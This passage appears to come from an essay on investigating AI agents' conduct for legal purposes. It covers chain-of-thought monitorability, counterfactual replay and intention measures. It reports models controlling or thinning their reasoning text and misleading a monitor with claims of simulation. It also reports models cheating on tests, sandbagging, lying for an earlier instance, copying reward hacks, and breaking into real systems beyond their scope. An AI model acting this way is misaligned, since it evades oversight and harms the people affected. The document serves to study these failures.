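Avoiding these mistakes may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet the model's ability to control that text increased during training. To measure this ability, OpenAI gives a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra for the name of an official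 and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra's chain of thought was about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still answered correctly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its reasoning text. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. That seems right, since following an instruction to write about a desk in its reasoning is quite different from concealing a crime unprompted. OpenAI has also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Still, a bland chain of thought is less reassuring when the model can produce one on request.

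More often, Astra writes less. OpenAI found that most of the drop in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought that omitted or weakened the evidence, and some were empty or nearly so. When Astra wrote more, most of the drop disappeared. Missing reasoning of this kind is at least easy to see, and an investigator should record the length of the reasoning before drawing conclusions from its content.

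Developers can try to reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training a model to be monitorable improved its chain of thought in several settings, though nobody has yet established how much of the improvement remains after further training.

A deployer that receives only a summary of the agent's reasoning also loses evidence. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, though they did not measure how often this happens. Lawyers would argue about exactly this missing material. For example, "This might be outside the task, but probably not" could become "The agent confirmed that the action was within scope". Such a summary could hurt the deployer as easily as help it, because it reads like a considered decision.

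Models also write differently when they appear to recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models in simulated research jobs at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason first and 26.5 per cent when it could not. It is unclear from these results whether the model suspected nothing in the other cases or did not write its suspicion down. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Astra for OpenAI and found such remarks in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. According to OpenAI, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it write less.

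This limits what a company can prove with clean test transcripts, because a model that behaves well and writes blameless reasoning when the situation looks like a test may do neither in ordinary use.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the billing agent's transcripts never mention maximising receipts. The hospital's lawyers would argue that the instruction therefore had no effect. The strength of that argument depends on how often the model mentions something that did influence it.

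The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of silence if the instruction influenced the agent by the probability of silence if it did not. Suppose the chain of thought mentions a real influence 25 per cent of the time, the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never mentions a false one. It would then be silent in 75 per cent of the cases with an influence and in all of the cases without one, so the ratio is 0.75.

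An investigator updates her odds by multiplying them by this ratio. If she thought beforehand that the two explanations were equally likely, her odds were 1 to 1. After the silence they are 0.75 to 1, so the probability falls only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent (0.75/1.75).

With the 69.7 per cent average that Young found in 2026, the ratio falls to 0.303 and the probability to about 23 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other rates from that study.

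| Source of the rate | Real influences acknowledged | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of influence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 | 25% | 0.75 | 43% |
| 12 models, hint about an earlier answer | 35.5% | 0.645 | 39% |
| 12 models, all hints | 69.7% | 0.303 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, all hints | 89.9% | 0.101 | 9% |

If the chain of thought from one of the best of these models doesn't mention an influence, that is fairly strong evidence against the influence. But how likely the influence already was matters as much as the rate. If other evidence had made it 90 per cent likely, the odds would be 9 to 1. At the average rate, the lack of any mention would reduce them to about 2.7 to 1, which is still a probability of 73 per cent.

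The hospital might add that the agent was silent in ten transcripts, or ten thousand. If the silences were independent, ten of them at a ratio of 0.75 each would bring even odds down to about 5 per cent. They are unlikely to be independent, because the same model with the same instructions will tend to leave out the same things. In the diagnosis experiments by Bürger and colleagues, the patient's sex went unmentioned in nearly every run that it influenced, so reading more of those transcripts would have made an investigator more confident that sex played no part, without giving better evidence for that conclusion.

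All these rates come from multiple-choice questions with artificial hints. An investigator would want a rate for the same model doing similar work under a similar influence, but in most cases nobody has measured one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish indicators for five conditions, all of which must hold for monitoring to work. These disclosures would at least show whether omissions from the chain of thought had become less informative since the previous model. Without a suitable rate, an investigator should give little weight, in either direction, to the fact that a chain of thought doesn't mention a simple influence. If it doesn't mention a long and difficult plan, that can be considerable evidence that there was none, provided that the transcript is complete and the model needed to write to carry out such a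 plan.

### Text that incriminates

Incriminating text usually deserves more weight than silence. A mention of an influence would prove that it was present only if the model never mentioned absent ones. Real models sometimes do, so the weight of a mention depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the model mentions real influences divided by the rate at which it mentions absent ones. Suppose a model mentions 70 per cent of real influences and falsely mentions an absent one 5 per cent of the time. The ratio is 14, and a mention raises the probability that the influence was real from 50 to 93 per cent. If the false rate is 20 per cent, the ratio is 3.5 and the probability rises only to 78 per cent.

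Young's study can't give a false-alarm rate, because the judge read only runs in which the hint had changed the answer. But false alarms do occur. In coding tests that OpenAI ran, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought looked suspicious although the finished work was honest. Some of them contained a forbidden shortcut that the model had tried and then removed.

An investigator should therefore compare a damaging passage with the tool calls that follow it. A passage is most persuasive when it describes a specific and unusual step and the agent then takes that step. Claude's reasoning about the expired Snickers bar is persuasive by this measure, because Claude decided against processing the refund and no payment followed. A remark that only mentions a limit is weaker evidence. In a selected set of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra considered the scope of its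 task in every run. It often then exceeded that scope, but a model that writes about limits so routinely will also do so in many runs where it respects them.

Searching for words that admit wrongdoing will miss some of the best evidence. OpenAI noticed that when GPT-5.6 Sol got round a constraint in an impossible coding task, it tended to describe this as bypassing the constraint. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI did not regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate concealment. The conduct was equally improper in both cases, but a prosecutor who compared only the wording would think Sol had behaved worse.

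### Text that excuses

An innocent explanation in a chain of thought deserves the least weight, because a model can write one whatever produced the act. OpenAI gave Astra health questions that included the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent medical rationale. (Unusually, its final answers were more open about the opinion than GPT-5.6 Sol's.) Similarly, if a billing agent always cited the treatment notes to justify its codes, its chain of thought would look much the same whether the notes or the instruction to maximise receipts had determined the codes.

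Another convenient excuse is that the agent took a real system for a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in OpenAI's system card, notes that in real incidents, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. Such a statement may report a mistake that caused the conduct, or it may be a plausible remark that had no effect on what the agent did. Anthropic corrected its diagnosis of one 2026 incident after the chain of thought misled its investigators.

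The most direct way to test an agent's excuse is to run the agent again without the supposed reason and see whether it acts the same way. Where that is impossible, the investigator can check whether the agent's other actions fit the excuse. If an agent wrote that Hugging Face was a simulation and then labelled its malicious code as temporary diagnostics, the false label would count against the excuse, because an agent in a simulation has no one it needs to deceive unless deception is part of the exercise.

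## Running the event again with one thing changed

The hospital says its billing agent chose higher codes because of the treatment notes, but a prosecutor suspects it did so because it was instructed to maximise receipts. The agent might well cite the notes in its chain of thought in either case, but somebody could remove the instruction and give it the same claims again. The agent should then choose the higher codes less often if the instruction was responsible, and go on choosing them if the notes were.

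Counterfactual replay means running the model again in the same situation with one factor changed. One new run proves very little because a model's output is sampled at random, so the investigator has to compare how often the agent inflates a code across many runs with and without the instruction.

### Setting up a replay

The investigator begins by restoring the model version, its settings, the system prompt, the memory files and the claims as they stood when the agent read them. She also needs the results the agent's tools returned. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, notes that a repeated run is a different experiment if the agent reads a live database or a web page that may have changed. It recommends snapshots and recorded tool outputs. In the hospital's case, a copy of the patient database and a dummy claims system would probably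 be enough.

She then runs the unaltered situation many times, which researchers call resampling, to find the base rate. If the agent inflated 5 per cent of real bills but inflates none in 200 replays, the restoration almost certainly left something out, and she should find it before testing any explanation.

Next she lists the rival explanations, which might include the instruction, vague treatment notes and a bad example in the agent's memory file. For each one she makes a change that should affect the conduct only if that explanation is right. She could delete the words about maximising receipts, or have a doctor add the exact length of each consultation to the notes. She runs each altered version many times, compares how often the conduct occurs, and then tests several changes together. She should write down the changes and the number of runs in advance, so that nobody can accuse her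 of trying variations until one gave the answer she wanted.

### The email to investors

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) call this kind of investigation model forensics and practised it mostly on models with published weights. They worked in MATS, a research training programme, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its largest client was a government agency in Myanmar, which used the company's product to watch an ethnic minority. Nobody had asked the model to report such things, but it disclosed the problem in 65 per cent of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane material, the model made no such disclosure in any run.

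The chains of thought suggested several motives, including concern for human rights, fear of breaking the law and a wish to protect the investors. The researchers tested each motive by changing the files or the instructions.

| Change | Runs in which the model disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The instructions no longer mention an automated workflow with little human review | 51% |
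| The legal review states that investors face no financial harm | 54% |
| The legal review states that the work is lawful | 56% |
| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| The model learns that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several of these factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect of these single changes, but the model still disclosed in about a third of runs. It nearly stopped disclosing only when the researchers removed several reasons at once.

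The effect of removing one reason also depended on which others were present. Moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate by only six points when the other reasons were present, but by 16 points, from 19 to 3 per cent, once the researchers had removed the main ethical and legal triggers and a passage suggesting that the company had misled investors. When an agent has several sufficient reasons to act, taking one away may change little. An investigator who tested the hospital's explanations only one at a time could find that each had a small effect and wrongly dismiss them all.

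### The reason the model gave most often

Singh and colleagues also had the model justify its edits to the email. In nearly all the runs where it disclosed, the model cited investor protection and legal compliance, and in 84 per cent it cited ethical concerns. In the replays, assuring the model about investors or the law lowered disclosure by about ten percentage points, while removing the ethical content lowered it by 30. An investigator who counted the stated reasons would have ranked the causes in the wrong order. The model's account matched the replays better when the researchers made it rank its motives, since it then usually put human rights first.

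Another of their tests complicates this. The researchers kept the surveillance material but changed who would receive the email. The model disclosed to the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, to a possible buyer in 56 per cent, to a reporter in 29 per cent, to a regulator in 23 per cent and to landlords in 11 per cent. They infer that the model was protecting people with money at stake, because a purely ethical objection should have led it to disclose to each recipient at more similar rates.

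Replacing investors with landlords lowered the rate by 54 points, more than removing the ethical content did. Protecting investors may therefore have mattered much more than the 11-point test suggests. Or the rate may have fallen because there was no reason to discuss a client in an email to a landlord. Both changes weaken the investor motive but give very different estimates of its strength. An expert should therefore report the exact change behind each rate rather than one number for "the effect of the motive".

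Asking the model about its conduct afterwards is no substitute for a replay. In another experiment, a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and often cheated by opening the file that contained it. When the researchers asked at the end of a cheating run whether the solution was legitimate, the model said yes in 16 of 20 cases, but it never said the solution was legitimate when it was shown the run as an outside reader.

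### How many runs are enough

Suppose, for illustration, that the rates of 65 and 35 per cent came from 100 runs each. The approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference between two rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where n is the number of runs in each condition. Here the square root is about 0.067, so the interval is 30 points plus or minus 13, or roughly 17 to 43 points. Chance is a very poor explanation for a fall of that size. Still, an expert who told a court that the ethical content accounted for exactly 30 points would be overstating what 100 runs can show.

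Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the interval for the six-point fall after the move to Sweden would range from a 7-point rise to a 19-point fall, so an investigator could not tell whether the country mattered. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true six-point difference would require about 1,000 runs in each condition. That may be practical for a short billing task, but hardly for an operation in which hundreds of agents work for days.

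An investigator who tests 20 irrelevant factors at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about one to look important by chance. To guard against this, she can require stronger evidence for each factor or repeat any striking result with fresh runs.

### The one run that did the harm

The rates describe what the agent tends to do, but a court may want to know why it acted on one occasion. The fraction that Bürger and colleagues use to measure unmentioned influences helps answer that. Disclosure occurred in 65 per cent of runs with the ethical content and 35 per cent of runs without it, so at least (65 − 35)/65, or 46 per cent, of the disclosures in runs with that content depended on it.

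If a disclosing run is picked at random, the probability that it would not have disclosed without the content is at least 46 per cent. It could be much higher, because some of the runs that disclose without the content might not have disclosed with it, and the rates don't show how many. The minimum exceeds 50 per cent only when a factor more than doubles the rate of the conduct.

This is less of a problem when the harm is spread over many runs. If the billing agent inflates 5 per cent of bills with the instruction and 1 per cent without it, at least 80 per cent of the inflated bills depended on the instruction. A health programme could use that figure to estimate how much of eight months' overcharging to attribute to the instruction, without deciding which particular bills depended on it. For a single event, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, the same figure would leave more doubt.

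An investigator can learn more about one run by starting the replay partway through its transcript. Kimi K2.5 cheated in the number game in only 6 of 99 runs. Singh and colleagues kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and let the model continue from there. The model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations, although the paragraph mostly restated the rules of the game and did not mention cheating.

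Whether cheating was typical of the model therefore depends on where the replay starts. The 6 per cent rate matters for foreseeability because a deployer would have seen it in testing. The 86 per cent rate helps explain the particular run, in which an early draw had apparently made cheating likely before the model wrote anything incriminating.

### A lie on behalf of an earlier run

In another of their experiments, the model DeepSeek R1 sat an easy maths test and found a note that seemed to come from an earlier run of the same model. According to the note, the earlier run had swapped in easy questions so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When later asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no 46.9 per cent of the time.

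R1's chains of thought suggested a motive other than the obvious one, an objection to the weapons. In one, it wrote that "we must be consistent with the previous instance's actions". To test this, the researchers kept the weapons in the story but attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee. R1's rate of deception fell to 7.4 per cent, while the other models' rates at most halved.

To test whether R1 trusted a note from itself more than one from an employee, the researchers checked how often it expressed doubt about each, and found little difference (12.2 per cent against 16.6 per cent). They conclude that R1 lied mainly to be consistent with its earlier self. The reason for the tampering also mattered. R1 concealed it in only one of 86 runs when its earlier self had done it for fun.

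Singh and colleagues then tested the reasoning itself, using a method from a 2025 paper on resampling, *Thought Branches*. *Thought Branches* argues that one chain of thought is not enough to interpret a model, and that researchers should study the whole range of chains that could have followed the prompt. Because a model may write a deleted thought again a few lines later, the method is to keep removing the thought whenever it returns. When Singh and colleagues did this with R1's sentences about its earlier self, deception fell from 46.9 to 33.0 per cent. The sentences evidently contributed to the lie, though they were not its only cause.

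A finer test gave weaker evidence. The researchers generated 50 continuations from just before each sentence in a transcript and 50 from just after it, and compared how often R1 hid the tampering. The largest difference they report is about 21 percentage points. With 50 runs on each side, the margin of error can be nearly 20 points, and they had picked the highest scores from a long transcript. They acknowledge that they did this for only two transcripts.

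If a real agent behaved like this, investigators would have reason to examine its memory file. The deployer may not have wanted any deception, but it would have let the agent save advice from one run for use in the next.

### The dispute over o3

Replay can also make it too easy to clear a model. Singh and colleagues gave R1 and OpenAI's o3 a simple arithmetic test. They told both models, in an accompanying document, that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, in 60.5 per cent of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6 per cent.

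The researchers concluded that misunderstanding explained nearly all of this sandbagging, though it looks like self-preservation. R1's reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted a high score or a low one. When the researchers edited the prompt and the document to remove the confusion, without telling the models to do their best, sandbagging fell to 4.2 per cent for R1 and to zero for o3.

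A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, disagreed about that model. The study had varied both the prompt and the threatened consequence. o3 still sandbagged in several versions that omitted the sentence about deployment that had supposedly confused it. It did not sandbag when the team substituted control consequences, although a model merely confused by the instructions should have sandbagged there too. The researcher claimed only that o3 acted partly to avoid the consequences.

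One of the forensics researchers accepted that these results answered his objection and that the team had worded its conclusion about o3 too strongly. He still thought the edits were informative, because the team had designed them for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, without searching for a version that worked.

The critic's broader warning, that some combination of edits will almost always make misconduct disappear, matters more for litigation. A company with free access to its own model could look for such a combination and present the result as proof of an innocent mistake. A prosecutor's expert could search just as selectively for edits that preserve the misconduct. Courts should ask each side how many versions it tried. A good explanation should predict both where the conduct will continue and where it will stop, and the explanation that o3 was confused failed that test.

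### Edits that change too much or too little

Singh and colleagues first tried to clear up R1's confusion by telling it that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. R1 still sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs. Its reasoning often mentioned the new sentence but gave priority to the threatened consequences. Someone who looked only at the rate might have concluded that confusion was not the cause, but the edit had failed to remove the confusion.

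An edit can also introduce a new influence. In the number game, the researchers changed the wording from that of a serious test to that of a casual game, and cheating by Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent. But the casual wording also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The fall may therefore understate the effect of the original wording.

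Two versions of the same edit can have different effects. In a variant of the email experiment, the client used surveillance to move people off land it wanted for infrastructure. Adding a general statement that this was lawful cut disclosure from 62 to 33 per cent, whereas adding one that cited particular laws cut it only to 46 per cent. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. An investigator should therefore test an important explanation with several differently worded edits.

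She should also read some chains of thought after each edit to check that the model understood the change as intended. The chain of thought only has to show how the model interpreted the new sentence, which is less than it would have to show to establish motive.

A model may also notice that someone has staged the situation. Kimi K2.5 mentioned this possibility in fewer than 10 per cent of runs in the email experiments, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model may not write down every suspicion. Investigators of a real incident have an advantage because they can use the original files instead of invented ones.

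### Putting a number on intention

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) offers a more formal way of using altered scenarios. The method starts with a Markov decision process, a model of the agent's world that lists every possible situation, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

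In their example, a car hits a pedestrian. For each moment before the collision, software calculates the probability of a collision under the car's actual policy, P(car), and under the reasonable policies most and least likely to cause one, P(max) and P(min). Two measures follow:

agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = [P(car) − P(min)] / [P(max) − P(min)]

Suppose the safest policy leads to a collision 10 per cent of the time, the most dangerous one 90 per cent of the time, and the car's own policy 74 per cent of the time. The agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.64/0.8, also 0.8. The car had a lot of control over the outcome and drove much as it would have if it were trying to hit someone. On sheet ice, the three figures might be 60, 70 and 68 per cent. The quotient would still be 0.8, but the agency would be only 0.1. The car could have done very little to change the outcome, so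 we can infer little about its aim from its choices.

The method averages both measures over the whole approach to the collision, giving more weight in the quotient to moments when the car had more control. In the case study, average agency had to be at least 0.5 to draw any conclusion. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counted as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

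The road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view, so the first calculation was inconclusive, with a quotient of 0.73 and agency of only 0.18. The software then generated similar scenarios, five at a time, varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. After 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient had reached 0.84 and agency 0.50, and the method stopped and classified the behaviour as intentional. A second car still had a quotient of 0.53 at the limit of 100 scenarios, so the method reached no conclusion about it. A third car had a quotient of 0.14, which counted as evidence that it had not meant to hit anyone.

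Stopping as soon as the numbers cross a threshold makes it more likely that the test will reach some conclusion, and the first car only just met the threshold for agency. A court would want to see what happened over the next 50 scenarios. The thresholds also do not correspond to any legal standard. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their method cannot establish what the agent believed. A car that mistook pedestrians for shadows might also get a high score. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), nevertheless presents the measures as useful for determining responsibility after unintended harm.

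The calculation requires the agent's policy and an accurate model of its world, but not the reward the agent was pursuing, which nobody can determine by inspecting a language model. An investigator could estimate the policy by resampling the agent and counting how often the harm follows. The best and worst possible policies are much harder to find, because an agent that writes text and runs programs has far too many options to list.

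A rough substitute would be to give the same model opposite instructions. Suppose the billing agent normally chooses the higher code for 30 per cent of ambiguous claims. It chooses that code for 2 per cent when told to bill as strictly as possible, and for 90 per cent when told to inflate. Agency is then 0.88 and the quotient is 28/88, or 0.32, which is inconclusive by the thresholds in the car study. But a model might refuse to inflate bills when told to, which would distort the upper figure. The quotient would also be low for an agent that inflated only the few claims auditors seldom check, even though that selectiveness would be rather good evidence of purpose. The idea of agency is more useful here than the quotient, because it points to the need to test the agent in situations where it had a real choice.

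### When other agents were involved

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly around other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and analysis of each in writing beforehand. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

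Seven per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent did. Anyone who replayed one of those agents without its teammates' work would probably have concluded that it rarely cheats.

Vaid then changed one detail of the record at a time. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating, but Vaid considers the altered labels stronger evidence of its effect.

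Who wrote the material also matters. In one experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat when another agent had written it, compared with 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. An investigator who writes replacements for lost messages could therefore badly underestimate the influence of the originals.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments with labels, because nobody assigned the cheating neighbours at random, apart from one planted cheater in each network. The results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

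The agents that attacked Hugging Face also read one another's messages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is unclear how strongly bad conduct spread among them, because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Replaying the event with and without the board could help show how much the messages contributed, but OpenAI has deactivated the model behind most of the attack.

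Such replays can also test precautions. Vaid found that when one teammate had cheated and the record did not label the work as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. If a similar replay showed that a cheap safeguard would have prevented most of the harm, it would support a claim of negligence or defective design without anyone deciding what the agent wanted.

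### What nobody can restore exactly

Even an identical request to the same model may produce a different answer. Software picks tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats its choices if it starts from the same number, called a seed. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services give varying answers even at a temperature of zero, when the software should always pick the most likely token. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a server processes several customers' requests together, and that the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The tiny rounding differences that result can switch which of two nearly tied tokens is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

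Engineers can prevent output from varying between runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable output from a seed but runs about 34 per cent slower on average. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem".

Exact repetition would be more useful for checking a transcript than for finding a cause. Once an edit changes one token, the rest of the run can diverge even with the same seed, so an investigator looking for a cause still has to compare rates. If the deployer had used repeatable software and saved the seed, the investigator could check a transcript by feeding in the recorded inputs and seeing whether the model produced the recorded text word for word. A mismatch would suggest that somebody had altered the record or that a setting was wrong.

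The outside world is harder to restore. Recorded tool results work only while the replayed agent makes the same tool calls as the original agent. If it sends a supplier a different email, no recorded reply exists, and someone has to simulate one. The investigator can avoid much of the guesswork by stopping each replay at the first decisive act, such as submitting a false bill. This does not work when the harm came from a long negotiation, because the supplier's simulated replies would influence everything that followed.

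If the developer has withdrawn the model, a related model is a poor substitute. In the number game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs and Kimi K2.5 in about 6 per cent. A company that replayed an incident on its newer, better-behaved model could truthfully report that the agent hardly ever cheats, but the result would be almost no evidence about the agent that caused the harm.

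## A case in which the chain of thought misled investigators

In 2026 Anthropic twice investigated the same attacks by its own models. In July it relied mainly on what the models had written and blamed an operational failure. By September it had replayed parts of the attacks, questioned the models partway through their transcripts and examined their internal calculations, and it no longer accepted the models' explanation.

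### The July explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments. The models had to break into fictional targets and find a hidden string. The prompt told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

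Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It also got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data, including customer data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. To open an account there, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in less than an hour. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's database.

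Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test setup than in the models' conduct. There was decent evidence for this judgment, since the prompt had misinformed the models, they had stuck to their assigned task, and their chains of thought mostly described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the systems were part of the exercise, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported as fact that Claude had believed this.

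The July account also contained contrary evidence. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the date as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs, and continued.

### The September correction

By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as its own security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In a full assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

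The misconfiguration was still the immediate cause, but Anthropic now found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, by which Anthropic means a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The chain of thought also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. When the monitor reviewed the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as permitted. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. A human investigator could take a similar precaution by reading the tool calls and results before the model's reasons for them.

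### Showing the model its evidence again

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the attack, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as real. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly treated about 1 per cent as real. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

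Mythos 5 was evidently able to recognise signs of the real internet. But the gap exaggerates its bias, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the attack, and the copies hadn't read the prompt's false statement about internet access. That statement made it reasonable to give less weight to signs of the real internet, though clear evidence should still outweigh it.

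The comparison is fairer for the internal research model because it covers a period when that model was testing whether the internet was real. At the time, the model classed 31 per cent of its evidence as real, and a separate copy classed 66 per cent as real.

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. The rate fell to about 15 per cent over the next 180 actions and was near zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later.

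Two experiments with similar questions gave very different results on whether Mythos 5 saw the danger when it chose its plan. Its answers indicated that it did 88 per cent of the time in one, but only 10 per cent of the time in the other, which started just before that choice. Anthropic acknowledges that the wording of a question changed the answers. An expert who gave a court only the higher figure would mislead it.

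The answers also varied with the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56 per cent of cases it went back to expressing certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

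### Replaying the decision

The best evidence against the July explanation came from counterfactual replay. Anthropic restarted the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the new evidence. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

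When Anthropic made a stronger edit, adding an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The model's view of its surroundings therefore did affect its conduct, but a little doubt about whether they were real seems to have been enough for it to carry on.

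A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 per cent when Anthropic put it three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity created a kind of momentum, which may also have affected how it read new evidence.

In its July account, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, since it was the newest of the three models. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

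Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that its target was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged the target, from 69 per cent of replays to 67. A banner forbidding access cut the figure to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's conduct therefore depended much more on whether access appeared to be permitted than on evidence that the company was real.

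### Re-enacting the attack from the beginning

These replays started from a transcript in which the model had already gone some way towards the attack. To avoid this, Anthropic also built new scenarios in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and ran them from the beginning with an AI system simulating the internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, respectively.

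The 82 per cent figure does not measure how often Mythos 5 would attack real people, because the AI system running the scenarios was trying to provoke misconduct. Also, whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its chain of thought treated, this time correctly, either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The comparison with other models is more useful because they faced similar scenarios. It suggests that the original attack was not a fluke and that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this conduct.

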